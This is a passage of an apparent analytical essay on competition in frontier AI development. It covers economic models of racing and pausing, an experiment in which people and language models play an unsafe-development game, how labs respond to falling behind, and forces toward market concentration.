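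This is compatible with the earlier finding that ignorance makes races safer, because the two models give competitors different information. Armstrong and colleagues let teams see how strong their rivals are but gave them no chance to respond to restraint, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms see that a rival has stopped and act on it. A lab that published only its benchmark scores would show its rivals how strong it is, but not whether it has stopped.

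Two of the assumptions here look doubtful for AI. The first is that stopping ends the danger. If models already in use stay dangerous, a firm faces much of the hazard whether or not it stops, and only a *rising* hazard gives it a reason to stop. A severe but steady danger would then not slow the race at all, and a higher level of danger could prolong it, since firms would have less of a future to protect. The second assumption is that stopping is permanent, but a lab can restart a training run whenever it likes. According to the paper, rivals' threats to restart could hold firms to an early stop, or could keep a race going well past the point where it should have ended.

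### Slowing down without stopping

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. Each of the two firms can choose any speed, from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any time. Safety work, in the labs and elsewhere, advances at its own steady pace. In this model, there is no risk as long as the leading firm's technology stays within what safety work can handle. Once the technology moves beyond that point, there is a risk, which may grow as the gap widens.

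Safety progresses at speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' full speed. If *g* is one half, a year of safety work makes half a year of full-speed development safe. A firm that paces moves at speed *g*, and a firm that races moves at full speed.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's lowers it. What matters is how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

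- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get if both race.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. This second cutoff is the profit growth from its own work that a firm gives up by pacing.

If the hazard grows with distance, the comparison uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.

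Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a firm's own development raises its profit by 20% a year, its rival's lowers it by 12%, safety work goes at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 10%. The cutoffs are then 4% and 10% a year. A 3% annual chance of catastrophe therefore counts as "low", and both firms race, though few people outside the firms would call that risk low. If safety work speeds up to three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 5%. Faster safety research therefore leaves firms less to gain from racing ahead, as well as making each step less dangerous.

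In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both firms can keep pacing if each would respond to the other's racing by racing forever. They can also keep racing, even though both would be better off pacing, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival. Even a small loss of profit can be enough to sustain the race. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by continuing to race.

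Firms that could have kept to a safe pace from the start may be unable to return to one later. If safety work has already fallen far behind, the leader would have to wait a long time for it to catch up, and would still be exposed to the danger while waiting, so it prefers to keep racing.

#### Hidden capabilities

All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress, but a lab's unreleased models can be well ahead of its public ones, by roughly three months in OpenAI's case. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a firm's work becomes visible to its rival. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can then race undetected for the whole lag, and it keeps the lead it has built.

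Pacing still fails when the hazard is low and survives any lag when it is high. In the middle range, it survives only if the lag is short enough, and the limit is very sensitive to the hazard. With the made-up numbers above and a constant hazard of 5% a year, pacing survives a lag of up to 2.8 years. At 4.1%, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about three months. If every rate were ten times higher, which may suit AI better, each limit would be a tenth as long. Three months of secrecy could then break an arrangement that looks quite sturdy at the original rates.

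One proposal is for labs to shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, work inside them and report on models before release. A lab might want this for selfish reasons, since its rivals would then have less cause to race against what they imagine it is hiding.

### Does a bigger catastrophe make firms more careful?

A greater hazard favours restraint in both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a greater catastrophe does not.

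In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. In a simplified version, let *q* be the chance of catastrophe, *D* the harm to each player, and *W* the prize for going first. A player who deploys expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, while a player who waits and lets the other deploy expects −*qD*. The difference is (1 − *q*)*W*, which does not depend on *D*, so a player who compares the two options will deploy even if the catastrophe would end humanity. As *D* grows, there are more situations in which both players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls these situations the "suicide region".

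Tan's algebra is right, but it assumes that the other player will go ahead anyway, with the same chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back too, which reduces the danger. So the disagreement is mostly about whether rivals reciprocate. Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 fits Tan's assumption better, since OpenAI rushed ahead anyway. But Anthropic had not announced that it was holding back or asked anyone to do the same, so this was a poor test of whether rivals would reciprocate a public offer of restraint.

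Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race at an expected loss, but only if the market is above a critical size. Dziuda gave the reason in an article by her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it "may as well participate and hope" to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation but keep investing. A rule that binds everyone would free them from a race that they expect to lose money on but have no reason to leave on their own.

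The critical size also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development in this model, but it can lower the risk in a small market and raise it in a large one. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk if there are only a few labs, because they might cut back on safety as well as speed.

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself. Premature deployment becomes more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike. Frontier labs build rather similar models, so the pressure to deploy too early may well be stronger in AI than the incentive to wait.

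### Three labs and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an example with three equal labs to examine how much faster a race goes. The example covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer.

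Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept a month that lowered the total hazard by 0.25%, which just makes up for getting their profits a month later. A lab that is racing demands about 8.3%. That figure has three parts:

- Discounting supplies 0.25%, as it does under the common rule.
- The hazard that each lab ignores supplies another 0.50%. A lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs three times as much safety to make up for the same delay.
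- The contest for commercial leadership supplies 7.5%. Earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, at its rivals' expense.

Discounting and the uncounted hazard together contribute 0.75% a month, a tenth of the contest's contribution. In general, the total is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. In the example, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

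| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

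The tiny research shares look odd, but the example has compute doubling every six months, so a very small share eventually does the work.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates for real labs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half of their compute on research, and then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5% is therefore what was left over because the other two forces did not account for the assumed speed. It is not evidence that commercial rivalry is ten times as strong as everything else.

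Gan tests how far the conclusion depends on these choices. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the uncounted hazard is removed first. The two forces multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 69% or 20%, depending on the order. Development under the common rule is still far slower than in the race, so this finding depends less on the assumed chance of catastrophe than the split does.

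#### One lab slowing alone

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement under the common rule. That is discouraging for a lab that hopes to lead by example, though a fall of 18 percentage points would still greatly benefit everyone else.

In UChicago Harris's more hopeful account of the Bueno de Mesquita model, if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The example is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

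More safety research would also lower the risk only partly, because labs would respond by racing harder. If every lab raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets up safety audits but no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as it was.

#### Publishing everything

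If every lab published all of its capability findings immediately, Gan's labs would slow down without any rule on speed. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so that lab would bear the full hazard that its work adds. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

The result is elegant but a poor guide to today's open-weight models. Developers release these models after a delay, which gives them a head start, and they keep much of their research private. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, which would get the published findings without joining the arrangement. The argument covers only how fast labs want to go, not what other people might do with dangerous findings.

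### Where the assumptions matter

The labs in Gan's model are identical, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model differ only if one has a head start. Real labs differ in revenue, compute and how much they need to win. A lab with a comfortable lead might take more care, as the leading team does in *Racing to the precipice*. But if the danger depends on the boldest lab, as in Polborn's 2025 model, we can learn little about it from the average lab's attitude to risk.

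In most of these models, everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is. Actual developers disagree widely about the danger, and nobody can measure it. With the made-up cutoffs of 4% and 10%, a lab that puts the annual hazard at 2% and one that puts it at 12% would disagree about what kind of game they are playing, and the first would race whatever the second did. This seems to me the most serious gap in the models, because honest disagreement could produce the same race as greed.

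Even the common rule in Gan's example accepts a 6% chance of catastrophe, because it serves the interests of labs motivated only by profit and leaves out everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about those losses would find it easier to pace. Other motives could lead labs to take more risk. Founders who started a lab because they feared a particular rival have what Armstrong and colleagues call high enmity, and will accept more danger to keep that rival from winning than a team that only wants the money. Experiments with human players, who bring such feelings with them, offer one way to check how people behave when they are losing a race.

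## What do developers do when they fall behind?

Economic models of racing assume that competitors calculate their best move, but people who are losing may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines what they do by having pairs of online volunteers play rival companies. The paper concludes that falling behind makes people take risks, but its data support that only weakly. There is better evidence that people take risks after a rival does.

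### How the experiment worked

In each round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Unsafe, each got 2 points, and if both chose Safe, each got 1. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

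Only the winner could suffer a setback, which came at the end of the race and wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

These rules strongly reward taking a small risk. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins outright, runs only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points. A player who is far behind also has little to lose by taking risks, because only winners can suffer setbacks. Even a calm player might therefore play Unsafe more when losing, and the experiment cannot distinguish that calculation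 from fear.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. They expected more Safe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels.

The 10% group played Unsafe 64% of the time. But the researchers recruited these players after the other groups, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age and sex, the effect of the maximum risk is no longer statistically clear.

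### What the players reacted to

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. It estimates how each circumstance changed the log-odds of an Unsafe move, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing Unsafe to the chance of choosing Safe.

The rival's last move mattered most. In a simple version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move raised the log-odds of a player choosing Unsafe by 0.863, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. In the most detailed version, the increase was 0.607 for players who had just played Safe, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. The p-value for that result, the probability of one at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.002.

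The evidence on race position is much thinner. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the log-odds of an Unsafe move by 0.296, with a p-value of 0.048. If the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round, the figure shrinks to 0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113. The direction also depends on what happened in the previous round, as adding up the coefficients shows:

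| Previous round | Change in log-odds per step ahead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind, if it is 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.30 | 57% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 | 46% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.21 | 45% |

People who had just played Unsafe, which they did more than half the time, were if anything less likely to repeat it when they were behind. Part of this difference may arise because habitual risk-takers move faster and so are overrepresented among the leaders, which makes leading seem to encourage more risk-taking than it does. This might hide a real urge to catch up, though it isn't evidence of one.

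Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that both results are exploratory, because they looked for them after their registered predictions had failed. Anyone who checks enough patterns will find a few by luck. If they had ten patterns to choose from, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The result on reactions to a rival's move would meet that threshold, but the result on race position would not.

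Both results are also weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which lets each pair have its own general level of risk-taking. The coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the one for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064). Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that were reckless throughout, though mutual copying would produce such pairs too.

Earlier tournament experiments give some independent support to the idea that losing encourages risk, since people often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning. A new experiment should test this idea by randomly assigning players to a lead or a deficit.

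The game differs from an AI race because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Every player also had a rival, so the data cannot show how much competition increased Unsafe play. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, helped fund the work.

### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also joined a follow-up in which language models played the game. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds:

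| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Most of the seven are small and cheap, and the leading labs have since released much stronger models.

People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into just three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was closest to the human one, made moves that were hard to predict from the state of the race.

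Not all the AI models shared the human habit of reacting to the opponent. For people, the opponent's last move supplied 48% of the information that a statistical model used to predict their next choice. The figure was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, playing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt described its company's executive as keen on risk, it instead played Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is misleading in the same way as the human data, because playing Unsafe helps put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices barely depended on its position.

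The models' instructions affected their play far more than their position in the race did. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured risk tolerance barely predicted Unsafe play. If labs let AI agents make development decisions, a sentence in the prompt could affect those decisions more than whether the lab is ahead.

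It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended on which letter meant safe. They report no such test for the seven models they compared with people, so a low rate of Unsafe play may reflect little more than a reluctance to pick an option called "unsafe".

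### Google, OpenAI and Meta try to catch up

Real companies have more than two options. They can move staff, buy talent, drop other products or spend more. Three well-known attempts to catch up combined these measures in different ways.

Google had developed much of the technology behind ChatGPT and had chatbots of its own, but it kept them from the public. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. The New York Times reported that managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT that same month and moved teams onto AI products. Google later planned to accept more risk in its releases, according to internal slides that the newspaper saw.

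On February 6, 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. A promotional demonstration contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that Google later caught up and by some measures took the lead, before falling behind again in 2026.

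**OpenAI, 2025.** Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. On December 1, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which soon leaked. He postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a daily briefing feature called Pulse so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

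OpenAI can't have developed that model in response to the memo, because development takes much longer than ten days, and the company said that it had been working on GPT-5.2 for months. The code red did clearly change the company's priorities. OpenAI briefly put off new sources of revenue to protect its main product, then began testing advertisements in February 2026.

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and the company postponed the largest one. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. Mark Zuckerberg named 11 recruits in his memo announcing the lab, most of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief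 technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were.

A year later, Meta was still trying to convince investors. Its shares fell nearly 8% in a day in July 2026 after it raised the lower end of its spending forecast, according to The Daily Upside's *Booming AWS Revenue Shields Amazon From Meta-Sized Backlash*. Pejic thinks Meta's models still have little influence in the market.

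Google had recovered by late 2026 and Meta had not. Both could afford to try almost anything, so money alone does not explain the difference. Google already had its own AI chips and two of the world's strongest research groups. Meta had to hire much of its new team from other companies, and it has had less time to catch up. With so few cases, any explanation is tentative.

In two of the three cases, the company that raised the alarm was still ahead in important ways. Google dominated search in 2022 and had a deeper research record than OpenAI. In late 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while Google claimed 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Both companies reacted to a rival's launch before they had lost their main business. OpenAI had also reacted to a rival in 2022, when it rushed out ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot. These reactions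 fit the stronger finding in the human experiment, that people react to what a rival has just done, better than the finding about being behind.

The cases provide less evidence about whether catching up is dangerous. In the experiment, the only way to go faster was to take more risk, but a company can also speed up by cancelling a side project. Google's change of mind about releasing chatbots looks like a reduction in caution. OpenAI's memo, as reported, mostly moved people from one product to another, and hiring researchers is not unsafe in itself. Determining whether hurried companies also shorten their safety tests would require evidence about the tests themselves.

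### Microsoft and Amazon let others lead

In 2026 the heads of two of the world's richest technology companies said they could do without the best model. On July 30 an analyst asked Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, whether the company needed a leading model of its own. Jassy replied that Amazon could have "a wildly successful business" without one, because no single model would "rule the world" (Gerut 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*).

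Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar case over several months. Neely (2026) reports in *The case for coming second (Semafor)* that in October he called the frontier labs "magical businesses" but said that AI was "not an industry where your initial success means anything". Nadella (2026), in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, then distinguished building intelligence from building with it, and argued that companies should match the amount of intelligence to the task instead of always using the most. He also welcomed the debate about pacing the most capable models, which is easier for Microsoft to do because it isn't selling them.

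Neither company has stopped building models. Amazon's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, admitted in June that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). Amazon then cut back its range of models in the same week as Jassy's remarks, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion*.

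But in the same answer to the analyst, according to VectorShift's transcript of the call, Jassy said that Amazon was still pursuing a frontier model. He wanted more control over its cost, speed and what it was trained to do well. He expected at least half a dozen comparable models within a few years, including one from Amazon. Microsoft announced seven models of its own in June. Both companies have given up on being first for now, but they are keeping the option to compete for the lead later.

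#### What makes second place bearable

A developer that falls behind can still profit from a competitor's success if it owns part of that competitor. Siegler notes that Microsoft and Amazon are each large investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, which was almost twice the $27.5 billion it earned from its operations.

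In the terms of *Racing to the precipice*, a stake in a rival lowers enmity, because the investor gains something if the rival wins. Lower enmity makes the paper's modeled race safer, but the formula assumes that all teams feel the same level of enmity. Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic, but Anthropic has no comparable stake in Amazon, so the investment gives only Amazon a reason to feel less enmity.

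Amazon and Microsoft also have something to sell to whichever developer wins. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from many developers, and customers spent more on it in that quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has committed to buying several gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft has its cloud business and the office software that companies already use. Meta had no cloud business of that size in 2025, which may be one reason it chose to catch up by spending heavily.

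Finally, the leaders must not become too powerful. If several good models remain available, a company that rents them can switch whenever a supplier raises its prices. Neely warns that if companies wait and one lab pulls decisively ahead, those that depend on other people's models "will negotiate from weakness". Nadella seems to share the worry. Battelle reports in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) that he warned in a June essay against every industry "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". That month he was also considering whether Microsoft should host cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to IANS's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns against AI concentration* (2026).

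These arguments serve the interests of the companies making them. Battelle notes that Nadella's proposed alternative would have businesses rely on companies like Microsoft, and Neely observes that Nadella's scepticism about the labs suits Microsoft's existing strategy. A company that has fallen behind also has an incentive to say that the lead doesn't matter. Spending is better evidence of whether Jassy and Nadella mean what they say, and Amazon's record is mixed. It trimmed its models, but it also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, more than Microsoft or Meta.

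Investors were happy with that, and Amazon's shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading, within two days of the fall in Meta's shares. Investors probably reacted differently because Amazon could point to cloud customers waiting for the new capacity. Jassy told analysts that AI labs were among the heaviest users of computing power, "consuming gobs and gobs of compute". When Amazon accepts second place in models, the race does not necessarily slow down, because Amazon still supplies chips and data centres to the companies in front. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it much harder to accept second place, since selling access to their own models is most of their business.

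## Does the market for frontier models tend towards a single winner?

OpenAI or Anthropic could accept second place if customers paid the runner-up nearly as much as the leader. To judge whether they would, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, look at the history of internet platforms. A pioneer attracted many imitators, and all of them lost money for years. Then most gave up, and the one or few survivors earned monopoly profits. Investors tolerated the losses because each hoped to own a survivor.

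### Forces towards concentration

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Serving each user costs extra, but far less. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the cost of serving one user and *n* the number of users, the average cost per user is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer spends $2 billion a year building models and $50 a year serving each user. The last column of the table multiplies the building cost by 3.5, the factor by which training costs rise each year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

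| Users | Average cost if building costs $2 billion | Average cost if building costs $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $90 | $190 |
| 100 million | $70 | $120 |
| 500 million | $54 | $64 |
| 1 billion | $52 | $57 |

If a developer with 500 million users charges just enough to cover its costs, a rival with 50 million that matches the price loses $36 per user in the cheaper case and $126 in the more expensive one. But growing from 500 million users to a billion lowers the cost per user by only $2 in the cheaper case and $7 in the other. High fixed costs are therefore a good reason to expect few developers, but a much weaker reason to expect only one.

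How many developers can survive depends on whether the cost of building models or demand grows faster. If four equal developers share $40 billion a year after paying to serve their users, each can spend $10 billion on building models. If that cost rises to $35 billion each, the market has room for two developers when the shared pool doubles and five when it grows fivefold. Korinek and Vipra could not tell in 2024 which would grow faster. Demand probably has lately, since Pejic puts revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI at roughly 50% a quarter, or about fivefold a year. That pace may already be over, given OpenAI's flat autumn and Anthropic's own warning of a slowdown.

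A price war could drive some developers out of the market sooner. When firms sell nearly identical products, they may undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer, which economists call Bertrand competition. At that price, $50 per user in the example, no developer recovers the cost of building its model, however large the developer is. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this kind of competition in 2024.

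**Economies of scope** also favour big general-purpose developers. The same model can correct prose, plan a holiday and find bugs in code, so its developer can enter a new line of business by training the model a little more. A specialist in only one of these businesses still has to build, rent or download a general model.

**Learning from usage** gives the leader less of an advantage than it seems to. More customers produce more examples of what people want and where a model fails, which should help the developer improve it and attract still more customers. But Korinek and Vipra note that this kind of data is not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such a loop can even favour a follower if extra data loses its value quickly enough. If every doubling of the data brings the same improvement, a follower that goes from one million conversations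 to two million gains as much as a leader that goes from 100 million to 200 million. Chatbots also have weak network effects compared with social networks, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins.

**Switching costs** probably protect leaders more, at least among consumers. People get used to one chatbot, and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for a second. Google and Microsoft can also put AI into office software that customers already have. A business that connects its own software to a model can change suppliers more easily, and routing platforms such as OpenRouter offer models from many developers through one connection. This may be why ChatGPT still leads among consumers while Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among businesses.

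Capital and chips are the hardest barrier to get around. Within 17 months of its founding, xAI had one of the three highest-rated models in the world, which Korinek and Vipra took as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. The amount needed has since become much larger. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A newcomer would also need a data centre for its chips, and a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build. Established labs can also try to restrict their rivals' funding. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI insisted that investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals.

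### How followers catch up

Followers can avoid paying for every discovery themselves, and the most disputed way of doing so is distillation. A developer gives a strong model, the teacher, a large set of tasks and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The student gets the results of the teacher's expensive training without repeating all of it. (In the original, stricter sense of the word, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible answers, which paying customers usually cannot see.)

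How well distillation works depends a good deal on the student's size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A student distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Students may also do well on familiar tests but worse elsewhere. Complex reasoning still seems to require large-scale training by trial and error, which the follower must do for itself.

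Many Chinese and open-weight developers have roughly a tenth of the compute of the leading labs. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows that gap several-fold without closing it. Distillation also works only while another developer is ahead and sells access to its model. A leader can keep its best model for itself or for chosen customers, though it then gives up revenue.

#### The dispute with Chinese developers

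Developers routinely distil their own models, as OpenAI does to make its "mini" versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is contentious. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, which could make a real difference, since about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

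OpenAI had made a similar charge against DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek replied in *Nature* later that year that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text written by OpenAI's models. That reply concerns only R1 and does not settle what DeepSeek or the other two companies did with Claude. Anthropic is also accusing its own competitors, and the number of tokens does not show how much a model improved by training on them.

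Copying only partly explains these companies' success, even if every accusation is true. The investment firm Sequoia Capital credits Chinese labs with world-class researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own, and argues that distillation mainly shortens the expensive final stage of reaching the frontier. It expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive but not to end it.

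#### Ideas, people and free models

Methods spread even without distillation, and sometimes other developers only need to know that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, but rich labs gain from this as well as lose, because they can offer higher pay. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Leading labs can also read their followers' papers and study their open-weight models. Because leaders and followers learn from each other, the gap between them stays small, but followers have no obvious way to take the lead.

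Open-weight models do more to keep one company from dominating, because any company with suitable hardware can run one and sell access to it. The investor Tunguz (2026) found in July that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model then seven months old, and that the cheapest cost about 90% less. A customer with an undemanding task can therefore avoid paying a leader's premium if an open model is good enough.

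### Prices since 2023

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

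The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly, before competition and better technology drive the price down. If the price kept falling by 66% a quarter, a developer that matched it and sold the same amount every quarter would earn, over a model's life, only about one and a half times its first-quarter revenue. Growing use makes up for some of this, but a lead is still worth a lot only while it is new, and the developer must pay for another model to renew it.

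These estimates are rough. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier ones that range from threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Part of the fall in prices could also come from investors' subsidies rather than better engineering. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss and that the curve might look much flatter if those losses were added to the price.

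Falling prices also don't mean that followers are winning. OpenAI made both models in the science example, so it was undercutting itself. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues for this reason that open models threaten the leaders less than they appear to. A follower that matches last year's best model at a tenth of its original price may find that the leader already sells the same ability for less.

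### How far ahead are the leaders?

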